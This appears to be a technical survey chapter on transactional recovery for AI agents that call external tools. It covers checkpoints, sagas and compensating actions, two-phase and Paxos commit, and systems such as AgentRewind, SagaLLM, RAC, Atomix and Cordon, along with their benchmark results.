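A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's context and, in some systems, its files. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses checkpoints to recover from the agent's own mistakes as well as to preserve progress. When the agent is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The software restores the context and working files to that point, adds the note, and lets the agent continue. The software reads the model's earlier replies and the tool results from a log, without repeating the model requests or tool calls.

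OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of 82 long engineering tasks without rewinding and 87.8% with it. When the software restored the context but not the files, success fell to 43.9%, lower than with no rewinding. An agent apparently does badly when its context doesn't match its environment.

Rewinding an agent past an external action always leaves its context inconsistent with what happened. AgentRewind restores only the working directory, so rewinding past the $40 charge would remove it from the agent's context but not from the customer's card. *ACRFence* (2026) reports that agents restored from a checkpoint also issue different tool calls than before, which duplicate detection can miss. The harness should therefore keep its log of external actions outside the checkpoint and show the agent any actions taken after the point it returns to.

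### The $40 charge, crash by crash

Suppose the harness forces three entries onto the disk in the course of the charge:

```
1  reply    charge $40 for invoice 1042
2  intent   action 17, key, exact request
3  result   success, charge number
```

It writes the first before doing anything else, the second before sending the request, and the third when the billing service answers. A crash can happen at six points.

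| Moment of the crash | Entries in the log | Customer has paid | What the restarted harness may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reply is saved | None | $0 | Ask the model again |
| Before the intent is saved | 1 | $0 | Create the intent from the saved reply |
| Before the request is sent | 1, 2 | $0 | Treat the outcome as unknown |
| While the request is in progress | 1, 2 | $0, perhaps $40 later | Treat the outcome as unknown |
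| After the charge, before the result is saved | 1, 2 | $40 | Treat the outcome as unknown |
| After the result is saved | 1, 2, 3 | $40 | Return the saved result to the agent and go on to the receipt |

The middle three crashes leave identical logs, so the harness can't determine from the log which of them happened. Another entry, such as "sending now", would not help, because the harness could crash between writing that entry and sending the request. The harness has to get the missing information from the billing service.

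If the service accepts keys and the saved key didn't expire while the harness was down, the harness resends the saved request with that key and saves the answer as entry 3.

Without a key, the harness has to query the charge's status. If the query finds the charge, the harness can write entry 3 and continue. If the query finds nothing, the harness has to wait, as it would after a timeout. It has no record of exactly when it sent the request, but it must have done so before the crash, so it can safely count the wait from the restart. With the earlier limits of 120 seconds for a late request and 5 seconds for the visibility lag, a new charge is safe if a query 125 seconds after the restart finds nothing. If nobody knows how late a request can land, the harness has to hand the charge to a person.

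This calculation assumes that the old harness has stopped. If it was only cut off from the network, it may still send the request after the new one has checked. A key would still prevent a second charge, but with only a status query, the new harness must first make sure the old one can no longer reach the billing service, for example by revoking its access.

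## Undoing completed steps with compensating actions

A later step of a task may fail even if the harness knows which of the agent's earlier actions took effect. Suppose the agent charges a customer $40 and then learns that the item is out of stock. The charge worked as intended, but the agent now has to refund it. The refund is a compensating action, a new action that offsets an earlier one.

### How a saga works

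In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed a systematic way to undo completed steps in database work that takes too long to run as a single transaction. Databases commonly lock the data that a transaction uses, so a transaction lasting several hours could block other users. Their alternative, the saga, is a series of short transactions T₁ to Tₙ, each of which commits as soon as it finishes. Every step except the last has a compensating transaction, C₁ to Cₙ₋₁.

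Chrysanthis and Ramamritham (1992), in *ACTA*, gave sagas a formal definition. If the steps run one after another, a saga must end in one of two ways:

```
success:               T1 T2 ... Tn
failure after step k:  T1 T2 ... Tk Ck ... C2 C1
```

The compensations run in reverse order so that none removes something a later step still relies on. Tₙ has no compensation because the saga succeeds when Tₙ commits.

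The definition also requires that each compensation Cᵢ begin only after Tᵢ has committed and the saga has aborted. If the saga aborts after Tᵢ has committed, Cᵢ must commit too. Real services don't always meet this last condition; for example, a hotel may refuse a cancellation. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* warns that compensations can fail and leave the system inconsistent.

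A compensating action undoes the effect of a step but doesn't necessarily restore the earlier data. Suppose a hotel has ten free rooms. The agent books one, leaving nine, and another guest books one, leaving eight. If the agent's cancellation reset the count to ten, the hotel could sell the other guest's room twice. The correct compensation adds one to the current count, making it nine.

A saga mainly gives up isolation, one of the four ACID properties. Each step is still isolated while it runs, but other people and programs can see the state between steps. If the agent books the last room and cancels an hour later, the hotel may have turned somebody away in the meantime. One countermeasure Microsoft lists is a "semantic lock", a mark on the record that shows an update is in progress. A saga also weakens atomicity, because a failed saga leaves a booking and a cancellation in the records,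 whereas a failed transaction leaves no changes.

### Going back or going forward

Running the compensations is called backward recovery. The alternative, forward recovery, is to retry the failed step and continue. AWS's *Saga patterns* recommends choosing by the cause of the failure. If the infrastructure failed, the saga can retry, but if the payment was invalid, retrying won't help and the saga should compensate.

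An agent can also replace the failed step with a different one. Microsoft's *Compensating transaction* notes that one failed step doesn't always require undoing everything, and gives the example of a customer who has booked three flights but can't get a room at a particular hotel. Conventional software can replace the failed step only if a programmer anticipated the case, whereas an agent can look for another hotel by itself.

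Some steps can't be undone, so the order of steps matters. In Microsoft's version of the pattern, the steps that have compensations come first, followed by the "pivot". Once the pivot succeeds, the saga can only go forward, so every later step must be safe to retry until it succeeds. For a trip, the agent might book a refundable hotel, then buy a non-refundable flight as the pivot, and then email the itinerary. The email tool must detect repeated requests, or retrying after a timeout may send the itinerary twice.

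### Rules for the harness

In a saga for an agent, the harness should do the following.

1. Register the compensation before acting. The log entry for a hotel booking should also name the tool that cancels it and the arguments that tool needs. A cancellation usually requires a booking reference. If the hotel assigns the reference and its reply is lost, the harness can't fill in that argument, so it should choose the reference itself where the service allows this.
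2. Establish the outcome before compensating.
3. Make the compensation safe to repeat. A refund can time out just as a charge can, so it needs a key of its own.
4. Record failed compensations. The software-architecture project arc42, in arc42's *Saga pattern*, recommends retrying them and alerting a person if the failure is permanent.
5. Put irreversible steps last, and check everything that can be checked before running them.

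Late commits make the second rule hard to follow. arc42 lists a "timeout race", in which a charge goes through after its refund. Suppose the $40 charge times out at 30 seconds and the agent decides to abandon the order. At 35 seconds it requests a refund, and the billing service replies that there is nothing to refund. The charge goes through at 90 seconds, so the customer has paid for an abandoned order.

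If the service accepts idempotency keys, the harness can resolve the unknown outcome by resending the charge with its original key and then refunding it. But if the first request never arrived, this creates a charge only to reverse it, which would incur a $1.50 fee at the imaginary company whose tool contracts appear above. If the service has a known time limit after which the charge can no longer go through, the harness can avoid the fee by waiting until then and querying for the charge.

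### A trip that breaks its budget

A task can need compensation even when no call fails. In Trofimov and Novikov's trip example, an agent with a €1,500 budget books a €900 non-refundable flight and a €700 hotel in parallel, for a total of €1,600. The agent can cancel only the hotel, so it loses the €900 it spent on the flight.

The loss depends on when the agent checks the total. The table compares several ways to book the same trip, assuming that cancelling the hotel and releasing a hold on the flight are free.

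| Booking method | What happens | Money lost |
|---|---|---|
| Both in parallel | The total is €1,600, and the agent cancels the hotel | €900 |
| Flight, then hotel | The agent has €600 left, finds that the hotel costs €700, and gives up | €900 |
| Hotel, then flight at any price | The total is €1,600, and the agent cancels the hotel | €900 |
| Hotel, then flight if it costs at most €800 | The flight is too expensive, and the agent cancels the hotel | €0 |
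| Refundable hold on the flight, then hotel | The total is €1,600, and the agent releases the hold and cancels the hotel | €0 |
| Price quotes for both, then booking | The quotes total €1,600, and the agent books nothing | €0 |

Putting the flight last therefore isn't enough, because the agent must also check the total before buying the ticket. A price quote lets the agent do this without affecting the outside world, but the price may rise before the agent books. A hold fixes the price for a while, though the agent has to finish the other bookings before it expires.

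Abandoning the trip may also be the wrong response. After booking the flight and hotel in parallel, the agent could keep the flight, cancel the €700 hotel, and look for one that costs €600 or less. If it finds one, the trip goes ahead within the budget.

### GoEX: pairing each action with its undo

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal for undoing agents' actions. It argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check a model's code before it runs. The system therefore lets the agent act first and gives the user a way to reverse the result.

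For calls to outside services, GoEX stores pairs of actions and undo actions. Developers can write the pairs in advance, or a language model can generate an undo action when the agent acts. Matching tools by name may not be enough to undo an action. For example, deleting Slack messages reverses sending one only if the call deletes the right number of messages. GoEX records whether each generated undo worked, on the principle that the model may be wrong at most once. Even one mistake may be unacceptable for an action such as deleting customer records.

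GoEX lets the user choose between two ways of undoing database changes. With "reversal", the database commits the change at once, and a model writes a second operation to undo it. Other users can keep working, but the undo may be wrong. With "versioning", GoEX leaves the transaction open until the user approves or rejects the result. The database then guarantees the undo, but performance is worse.

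GoEX can test an undo before relying on it. A model builds a small stand-in for the database. GoEX runs the action and its undo there, then reports the result to the user. For files, it runs both on a copy of the folder and compares the contents. The database test could catch an undo that restores the wrong rows, but not one that fails because the real database contains something the stand-in lacks.

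Patil and colleagues acknowledge that some actions, such as sending email, cannot be undone. For these they propose "damage confinement", which means limiting in advance what the agent can do, such as letting it read email but not send it. Their implementation searches the user's request for the name of a service and releases only that service's credentials. A request to send a Slack message would give the agent access to Slack but not to the user's bank, though the agent could still send the wrong message to the wrong person on Slack. The paper presents a design and reports no measurements of how often the undo actions worked.

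### SagaLLM: tracking what depends on what

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to tasks that several language-model agents share. The software sits between the application and the agents, and its three parts preserve important context, validate the agents' outputs, and manage transactions and compensations.

The transaction part keeps a dependency graph,

D = {(oᵢ, oⱼ, cᵢⱼ)},

where operation oⱼ depends on operation oᵢ under condition cᵢⱼ. For a trip, the hotel booking might depend on the flight under the condition that check-in is not before arrival. If the flight fails, the software follows the graph to find which other bookings to cancel, and the agents then replan only the affected part of the trip.

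Validation also happens at two levels. Some checks test a single agent's output, for example whether it has the right format, preserves the facts it was given, and stays within the budget. Others test the exchange between agents, for example whether each operation's prerequisites are complete. If an output fails a critical check, the software compensates for the steps already taken. The validating agents get short contexts because Chang and Geng found that models lose track of constraints in long ones.

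In the paper's own travel design, the outbound flight comes first because the hotel dates depend on it, which conflicts with the rule of putting irreversible steps last. If a later hotel booking fails, the agent has to cancel the flight and pay any airline fee. A refundable hold on the flight would resolve the conflict, because the agent could set the dates before paying for the flight.

In March 2025, Chang and Geng tested the language models Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and o1 on four planning problems from a benchmark called REALM-Bench. In one problem, a family must have Thanksgiving dinner ready at 6 p.m. without leaving the oven unattended, and then one relative's flight is delayed by three hours. Claude 3.7's revised plan left the oven unattended, allowed 30 minutes for a one-hour drive, allowed too little time for the side dishes and moved dinner to 6:30.

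Another problem involves collecting wedding guests from an airport, and an accident triples travel times at 1 p.m. DeepSeek R1's new plan had the driver leave for the airport at about 1 p.m., although he had already arrived at 12:40. An agent that loses track of what it has done can't reliably undo it. SagaLLM guards against this by keeping a permanent log of completed actions outside the model's context.

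Chang and Geng write that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but o1's schedule also got everybody to the wedding photographs on time. They describe how SagaLLM would repair the plans and rate it with labels such as "Always" and "Guaranteed", but give no success rates. The problems were scheduling exercises with no real bookings to cancel. The results are evidence that models replan badly after a disruption, but they don't show how well SagaLLM's compensations work on outside services.

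### RAC: compensating from a log

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, leave the agent as it is and add recovery around it. Their software intercepts every tool call and writes a "pending" entry to a log before the call runs. If the call fails, RAC proceeds in this order:

1. It retries the call, unless the error looks permanent.
2. It asks a language model for an alternative tool and tries that.
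3. It rolls back the task by running the compensations in reverse order.
4. It adds a report of what happened to the agent's context, and the agent continues from there.

RAC gets the compensations from the developer's settings or from a proposed Model Context Protocol annotation, `x-compensation-tool`, which names the tool that reverses the annotated one. If neither source specifies a compensation, RAC queries a language model for one.

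Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM, a plain agent, and the same agent with instructions and examples for recovering from failures. SagaLLM's published code didn't run, so they tested a version they had repaired. Most runs used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with three attempts per problem.

On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, RAC and SagaLLM succeeded in 97% to 100% of cases in each of three industries, compared with 45% to 90% for the plain agent. A case also counted as a success if the agent left no side effects and passed it to a person. In telecom, RAC and SagaLLM had almost equal success rates, but RAC completed 99% of the cases and SagaLLM only 2%.

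Perera and colleagues also wrote three problems with failures that the instructions didn't mention. In two of them, the agent schedules jobs on machines that break down, either temporarily or permanently. In the last, it books flights for three people, and the third booking always fails, so the agent has to cancel the other two. The researchers also ran these problems with OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

| Problem | Model | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
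|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary breakdowns | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Temporary breakdowns | GPT-5.4 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Permanent breakdowns | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Permanent breakdowns | GPT-5.4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Third booking fails | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
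| Third booking fails | GPT-5.4 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

RAC did best overall, but it succeeded in only two of six runs on the flight problem, which is the clearest test of compensation. Perera and colleagues attribute the worse results with GPT-5.4 to hallucinations. In these runs, a language model chose RAC's compensations. They also tested compensations specified by hand on other problems, but report no results for these on the flight problem, so it's unclear whether a proper tool contract would have prevented the failures. Three runs per cell are too few to conclude much about the differences between models.

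SagaLLM's results show that compensating too readily is also hazardous. On the problem with permanent breakdowns, Perera and colleagues removed SagaLLM's limits, and it replanned ten times, used 5 million tokens and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. This only wastes computing time in a simulator, but with real services an unnecessary refund may be impossible to reverse.

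If RAC can't find a compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this because raising an error would block harmless tools, such as one that prints text. But a non-refundable flight also has no compensating action, so RAC would wrongly treat buying the €900 ticket as harmless. A tool contract avoids this mistake by recording "no effect" and "no way to undo the effect" as separate values.

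RAC also doesn't establish whether a failed call took effect. As Trofimov and Novikov point out, it has no idempotency mechanism. If the acknowledgement of a charge is lost, RAC may retry and charge the customer twice. Because rollback works from the list of completed actions, it may also miss a charge logged as failed. RAC therefore needs the keys and outcome queries described earlier as well as its log.

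RAC rolls back the whole task when retries and alternatives fail. In the trip example, no call fails, so RAC would react only if the developer had written a budget check. RAC would then roll back every booking, even though replacing the hotel might have been enough.

### What compensation leaves behind

A compensating action can correct the final records without undoing all the harm the task caused. Suppose an agent charges a customer $40 twice and then refunds the second charge. The billing service's total is then correct, but the customer was short $40 until the refund arrived, and another payment may have failed in the meantime. The company may also have lost a processing fee.

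For email, the closest thing to a compensating action is a second email. A correction may be enough if the agent sent a receipt with the wrong amount, but it can't undo the disclosure if the agent sent one customer's address to another.

Compensating actions also don't undo what other people did in response to the original step. If a colleague receives the hotel confirmation and buys a non-refundable ticket for the same dates, cancelling the hotel doesn't refund her ticket, and the harness may have no record of her purchase.

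Some tasks require an agent to act before it can be certain the whole task will succeed, even though the effects that compensation can't undo seem to favour waiting. For example, an agent negotiating with a supplier has to make an offer to find out whether the supplier will accept it. A price quote or an expiring hold doesn't help, because the supplier decides only after seeing the offer. For such tasks, acting first and compensating later may be the best option. The agent can still reduce the risk by making one offer at a time, and only on terms its user would be willing to honour.

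## Holding effects back until the whole task can commit

A refund or a cancellation repairs an effect that has already reached the outside world. A harness needs fewer repairs if it holds effects back until every step of the task can succeed and then releases them together. Databases do this with two-phase commit, which every service involved must support. Most services that agents use don't, so recent systems for agents imitate parts of it without the services' support.

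### Two-phase commit, message by message

*Transaction Management in the R\* Distributed Database Management System* (Mohan, Lindsay and Obermarck, 1986) describes the protocol in an experimental IBM database spread over several sites. One process, the coordinator, deals with the application and exchanges messages with a participant at each site.

Suppose an airline and a hotel both took part, and an agent wanted to book the €900 flight and the €700 hotel together or not at all. A successful booking would need four kinds of message.

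| Message | Sender | What the sender does first |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Coordinator | Receives the agent's request to commit |
| Yes vote | Airline and hotel | Each forces a "prepare" record onto its disk |
| Commit | Coordinator | Collects both votes and forces a "commit" record onto its disk |
| Acknowledgement | Airline and hotel | Each forces a "commit" record onto its disk |

The trip is booked as soon as the coordinator's "commit" record is on disk, even if the hotel hasn't yet received the message. Once both participants acknowledge the commit, the coordinator writes an "end" record and stops tracking the transaction. If either participant votes "no", it undoes its own part at once, and the coordinator tells the other to abort.

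Each record has to reach the disk before the matching message goes out. Suppose the hotel voted yes and crashed before saving its "prepare" record. On restarting, it would find an unfinished booking with no record of a vote and would undo it. Meanwhile the coordinator, having received two yes votes, would commit the flight.

The same rule makes an early coordinator crash harmless. If the coordinator restarts and finds no record of a decision, it can't have sent a "commit" message, so it replies "abort" to any participant that queries it.

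### Why participants can get stuck

A participant can withdraw at any time before it votes yes, but not afterwards. The textbook chapter *Distributed Recovery* uses the term "uncertainty period" for the time between a participant voting yes and learning the decision. If the coordinator crashes during that period, the hotel can't cancel, because the airline may already have received a "commit" message. It can't confirm either, because the airline may have voted no. The hotel has to keep the room locked until the coordinator recovers.

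Mohan and colleagues considered such failures too rare to justify a protocol with more overhead. They gave operators a command that forces a stuck transaction to commit or abort, and suggested first telephoning the coordinator's site to find out the decision. An operator who guessed wrong would leave the trip half booked.

According to the University of Washington's *The Bad News Theorems*, a communication failure can block a participant under every possible commit protocol. To eliminate the uncertainty period, a participant would have to cast its vote and learn everyone else's at the same instant.

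Engineers can, however, stop a single crashed coordinator from blocking every participant. Three-phase commit is meant to do this with an extra "pre-commit" round. But Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, knew of no version with both a complete algorithm and a correctness proof. These protocols usually appoint a new coordinator when the old one fails, and a classic textbook treatment omits what a participant should do if two processes claim the role.

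Gray and Lamport's alternative, Paxos Commit, is based on Paxos, an algorithm that lets a group of machines settle on one value even if some of them fail. The machines that store the votes are called acceptors, and a process called the leader does most of the coordinator's work. With 2F + 1 acceptors, the protocol can make progress as long as F + 1 are working. For F = 1, there are three acceptors, and a booking goes like this:

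1. The leader asks the airline and the hotel to prepare.
2. Each sends its vote to the acceptors.
3. Each acceptor saves the votes and reports them to the leader. A vote is settled once two of the three acceptors have saved it.
4. The leader announces "commit" if both settled votes are "prepared", and "abort" otherwise.

If the leader crashes, another process takes over and queries two of the three acceptors. Any two include at least one that saved each settled vote, so the new leader finds every settled vote. If neither acceptor has a vote from the hotel, the new leader proposes "aborted" on the hotel's behalf. If two processes act as leader at once, they may delay the decision, but they can't reach different decisions.

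When some processes share machines, a transaction with five participants and F = 1 needs 17 messages under Paxos Commit, compared with 12 under two-phase commit. Both protocols have the same delay from writing to disk. Two-phase commit is the special case of Paxos Commit with F = 0 and a single acceptor. With F = 1, Paxos Commit still stalls if two of the three acceptors fail, and a hotel that loses its network connection after voting still has to wait.

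Another approach keeps two-phase commit and runs each participant on several machines that stay in agreement through Paxos. *Consus* (2016) explains that Google's Spanner does this, and *The Computer System Trail* (2026) often recommends it over three-phase commit.

### Why an email server cannot vote

A participant that votes yes guarantees that it can still either complete its work or undo it. Mohan and colleagues assume that every participant can first perform its actions provisionally. A mail server has no provisional stage, because it passes on any message it accepts. An ordinary web interface for booking a room has none either, because its only call makes the booking.

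Even a hotel whose software supports two-phase commit has a reason not to take part. After voting yes, it couldn't sell the room to anyone else until a stranger's harness sent the decision to commit or abort. Standards for two-phase commit between web services exist, but they work only if every service in the transaction implements them.

Try-Confirm-Cancel requires less of the service. The "try" call makes a reservation, "confirm" makes it final and "cancel" releases it. The hotel can let a reservation expire so that a crashed harness can't tie up the room indefinitely, but this also weakens the guarantee. Suppose the hotel's reservation expires at 12:10. The harness confirms the flight at 12:09 and then crashes for two minutes. When it tries to confirm the hotel, the reservation has expired, and the agent has a flight without a room.

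Staging can work without any support from the service, because the harness keeps the request and sends it at the end of the task. The harness can always discard an unsent email, but the mail server may reject the message when the harness sends it. The agent also has to continue without the real reply. It can usually do without a receipt, but it may need a booking reference for the next step.

### Atomix: when an effect may become final

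*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) presents software that sits between an agent and its tools and controls when each effect becomes final. Many harnesses treat an effect as final when the tool returns, but Atomix separates running the tool from settling its effects.

Each tool needs an adapter, a short piece of code that contains much of the same information as a tool contract. The adapter lists the records a call touches, the call's effect class, an idempotency key and, where possible, a compensating action. The harness groups calls that must succeed or fail together into a transaction, which has four stages.

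1. Record: while the agent works, Atomix logs every record that the agent reads, with its version number, and every effect.
2. Seal: when all the calls have returned, the harness declares the log complete. Any later addition aborts the transaction.
3. Check progress: Atomix waits until no earlier work on the same records can still arrive.
4. Settle: Atomix commits or aborts, and treats each effect according to its class.

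The third stage relies on numbering. Atomix gives calls increasing numbers, and a transaction's number e(T) is the highest among its recorded reads and effects. Each record r also has a number, frontier(r). The harness may raise frontier(r) to e only when every transaction with a number below e that touches r has finished. If R(T) is the set of records that transaction T read or may change, T can commit only when

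frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T).

Suppose transaction 5 cancels a hotel booking, transaction 7 changes the dates of the same booking, and transaction 8 reserves a car. Transaction 7 has to wait, because the booking's frontier can't reach 7 until transaction 5 has finished. Transaction 8 touches nothing that the others touch, so it can commit immediately.

Transaction 7 is still unsafe after waiting for transaction 5 to finish, because the booking no longer exists and the agent's plan to change its dates is obsolete. Atomix therefore compares version numbers before committing. If a record has changed since the agent read it, Atomix aborts the transaction and schedules a retry based on the new state.

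Settlement depends on the effect class.

| Class in Atomix | When the agent calls the tool | On commit | On abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, with or without a cost | The tool runs | The effect stands | Atomix runs the compensating action |
| Bufferable, such as a local file write | Atomix stages the change | Atomix applies it | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible, such as an email | Atomix holds the call | The tool runs | Atomix discards the call |

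#### A booking with a held-back email

In Mohammadi and colleagues' main example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, and then emails a confirmation to the customer.

| Event | Effect outside | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes three reservations | All three exist | Three real confirmations |
| The agent calls the email tool | None | A notice that the email is queued |
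| The harness seals the transaction | None | Nothing |
| The frontiers reach the transaction's number | None | Nothing |
| Atomix commits | The email goes out | A notice that the task has committed |

If the airline refuses the flight, Atomix discards the unsent confirmation email and cancels the other reservations in reverse order. The hotel may keep a cancellation fee, which Atomix reports as unresolved. Atomix isolates only the work that passes through it, so the hotel's staff and other guests can see the effect of the reservation before the transaction commits.

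Atomix doesn't check whether a result makes sense, but an engineer can add a check that does this just before commit. In 22 tests where the result was invalid, Atomix committed all 22 results without the added check and none with it.

For the trip with a €1,500 budget, whether a budget check at the end helped would depend on how the adapter classified the non-refundable flight. If the adapter classified it as "reversible at a cost", Atomix would buy the ticket immediately, and the check would come too late to save the €900. If the adapter classified it as "irreversible", Atomix would hold the purchase, the check would show a total of €1,600, and the agent would lose nothing on the flight.

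### How Atomix performed under faults

Mohammadi and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on retail tasks from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service problems, and made tool calls fail at random. A run counted as a clean success only if the agent completed the task without duplicates or leftover effects. They built the alternatives in one harness, so the results compare mechanisms rather than finished products. The table shows most of the alternatives.

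| Method | No faults (10 tasks) | 10% of calls fail (30 tasks) | 30% of calls fail (30 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 60% | 73% | 57% |
| Checkpoint replay | 60% | 63% | 53% |
| Try-Confirm-Cancel | 60% | 40% | 3% |
| Sagas | 60% | 37% | 7% |
| Optimistic checks | 60% | 23% | 7% |
| No protection | 50% | 27% | 0% |

At the 30% fault rate, Atomix succeeded in 17 runs and checkpoint replay, which restores saved state and runs the task again, succeeded in 16. The two were statistically tied at this rate and over 114 runs at the 10% rate. Both did far better than the other methods, which scored between 0% and 7% at the 30% rate. The samples are small, though, and Atomix scored higher with 10% faults than with none, which can only be due to chance or a difference between the tasks.

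It is also unclear which faults Atomix handles better than the alternatives do. When the only fault was lost acknowledgements, at a 10% rate, Atomix scored 63% and the alternatives scored between 20% and 57%. When the only fault was duplicate delivery, Atomix scored 67%, but the agent with no protection scored 73%. The pattern was reversed in a simpler simulation, where four alternatives that retried failed calls all scored 100% with lost acknowledgements but only 56% to 66% with duplicates, while Atomix scored 100% with duplicates.

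The advantage shrank when faults came in bursts of three, as they might during an outage. Atomix then succeeded in 20 of 30 runs and the unprotected agent in 18. Mohammadi and colleagues describe their fault rates as a way to create stress, not an estimate of how often real services fail.

#### Emails that should never have gone out

Atomix and checkpoint replay differed more when a task had to abort before sending an email. Mohammadi and colleagues tested five reasons for aborting, including a failed tool, a timeout and a stale read, running 100 trials of each. They counted an email as a leak if it reached the test server despite the abort.

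| Method | Leaked emails in 500 trials |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Try-Confirm-Cancel | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Sagas | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |
| Atomix with the email tool in the wrong class | 300 |

Every method delivered all 500 emails in matching trials where the task succeeded, so Atomix didn't avoid leaks by blocking all emails. Sagas leaked because they send the email first and compensate later. Checkpoint replay leaked when a tool failed or timed out, because its retries sent the email.

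Atomix holds an email until commit, so an abort before commit can't release one. Its zero therefore follows fairly directly from its design, and the test mainly confirms that the code implements it. Try-Confirm-Cancel did equally well once the researchers had written the handlers it needed for the email tool. Those handlers took about 50 lines of code per tool, compared with about 17 for an Atomix adapter.

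### Several agents changing the same records

Agents that share records can interfere with one another even if no call fails. Suppose one agent is cancelling an order while another changes its delivery address. Each reads the order, spends a second or more generating a plan, and then writes. The agent that writes last may be acting on an outdated version of the order.

The usual remedies handle that planning time differently. A lock on each call prevents two writes at the same instant, but the harness releases it between the read and the write, so another agent can change the data while the model plans. A lock on the whole workflow prevents that, but every other agent has to wait while the model generates text. Optimistic checks use no lock and work like the conditional writes described earlier.

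Mohammadi and colleagues compared these remedies with Atomix. The first two columns show results for four agents working on the same order over 100 runs, and the last column shows results for eight agents working on different orders.

| Method | Conflicting writes per run | Average wait, same order | Average wait, different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| Optimistic checks | 0 | 0 ms | 0 ms |
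| Lock on the whole workflow | 0 | 112 ms | 105 ms |
| Lock on each call | 4.91 | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| No protection | 4.97 | 0 ms | 0 ms |

Locking each call barely helped. Locking the whole workflow was safe, but it delayed agents that had no conflict, and the delay grew with the number of agents. With 64 agents working on different orders, a single global lock made each task wait 2.4 seconds on average, while Atomix caused no wait.

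Optimistic checks rejected three writes per run when four agents using a real language model competed for an order, and seven when eight agents competed. Mohammadi and colleagues treat these rejections as a drawback that Atomix avoids. But Atomix also aborts and retries work that relied on stale reads, so the two methods are more similar than they appear from the rejection counts.

A final test combined shared records, faults and confirmation emails. At a 10% fault rate, 84% of runs had no errors with Atomix, compared with 82% with optimistic checks, 81% with the workflow lock and 79% with Try-Confirm-Cancel. These differences were not statistically significant. Atomix did make agents wait when GPT-4o-mini generated the plans, for 635 ms per run compared with 1,651 ms for the workflow lock.

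A company with only a few agents could therefore get much of the benefit by checking versions before each write and holding emails until the end of the task. Atomix adds one mechanism for both, which matters more as the number of agents and tools grows.

### What Atomix takes on trust

Atomix can't detect a mistake in an adapter. Mohammadi and colleagues introduced errors deliberately and ran 200 trials of each.

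| Error in the adapter | Result in 200 trials |
|---|---|
| Lists too many records | No violations, but unrelated tasks may wait |
| Lists too few records | 66 violations of the order rules |
| Gives the wrong effect class | 17 leaked irreversible effects |
| Omits a compensating action | 35 leaked effects, with an alert |

An engineer who is unsure which records a tool touches should list more rather than fewer, because listing too many is safe and listing too few is not. The harness also has to raise the frontiers correctly. When the researchers made it raise them too early, all 200 transactions committed out of order.

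The experiments used GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, all released in 2024 or 2025. Newer models might recover from more faults unaided, which would reduce Atomix's advantage in completing tasks. The leak results should change less, because the software controls when the email goes out. The prototype also runs as a single process, and Mohammadi and colleagues don't claim that it produces exactly-once effects after crashes in a larger deployment.

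### Cordon: checking the task as a whole

In Atomix, an optional check determines whether a task should commit. Making that decision is the main purpose of Cordon (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which is designed for agents that edit files, run commands and send messages.

Cordon applies the agent's file changes to a shadow copy, where the agent can see them, and leaves the real files unchanged. It puts external actions in an outbox, similar to the transactional outbox but with a check before release. Cordon also tracks which results the agent used to produce each change or message.

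These links matter because a harmful task can consist of ordinary steps. Suppose an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a password, summarises the log, and drafts a message to a wide group of colleagues. Each step is normal, so software can detect the problem only if it can connect the message to the password.

Chen and colleagues write the condition for committing a transaction T as

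commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D).

C combines the user's current intent, the agent's permissions and the system's policy. E is the set of external effects, which must all still be in the outbox. W and D are the local writes and deletions, which Cordon must still be able to undo. If the transaction passes, Cordon moves the shadow changes into the real files and releases the approved messages. Otherwise it discards both.

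Before committing, Cordon writes a manifest of everything it is about to do. After a crash, its next step depends on how far the transaction had progressed.

| State at the crash | What Cordon does |
|---|---|
| Prepared, with no record that a command ran | Aborts |
| Some commands may have run | Asks for manual review |
| Checking the task | Checks it again |
| Committing local changes | Finishes if the files still match the manifest, and otherwise rolls back |
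| An external effect has gone out | Doesn't resend it without evidence that the first dispatch failed |

#### Tests on 45 risky workflows

Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows in which an agent with several tools would end up breaking a policy, for example by changing a sensitive setting, disclosing confidential data or deleting too many files. They compared Cordon with simplified versions of existing safeguards, such as filters on outgoing text and rules for individual tools.

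| System | Stopped before commit | Detected afterwards | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Existing safeguards | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

The result supports checking the whole task, since filters and single-tool rules lack the necessary information. It doesn't show that Cordon would stop every risky task, because a risk that no rule describes could still pass. Chen and colleagues chose five kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address and combined each with nine kinds of existing safeguard.

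A system could also score 45 out of 45 by blocking everything, but Cordon did not measurably reduce success on ordinary tasks. The success rate was 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it on a subset of τ-bench, and 100% either way on a subset of Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. When a person approved every risky step, the average time for the 45 workflows rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds.

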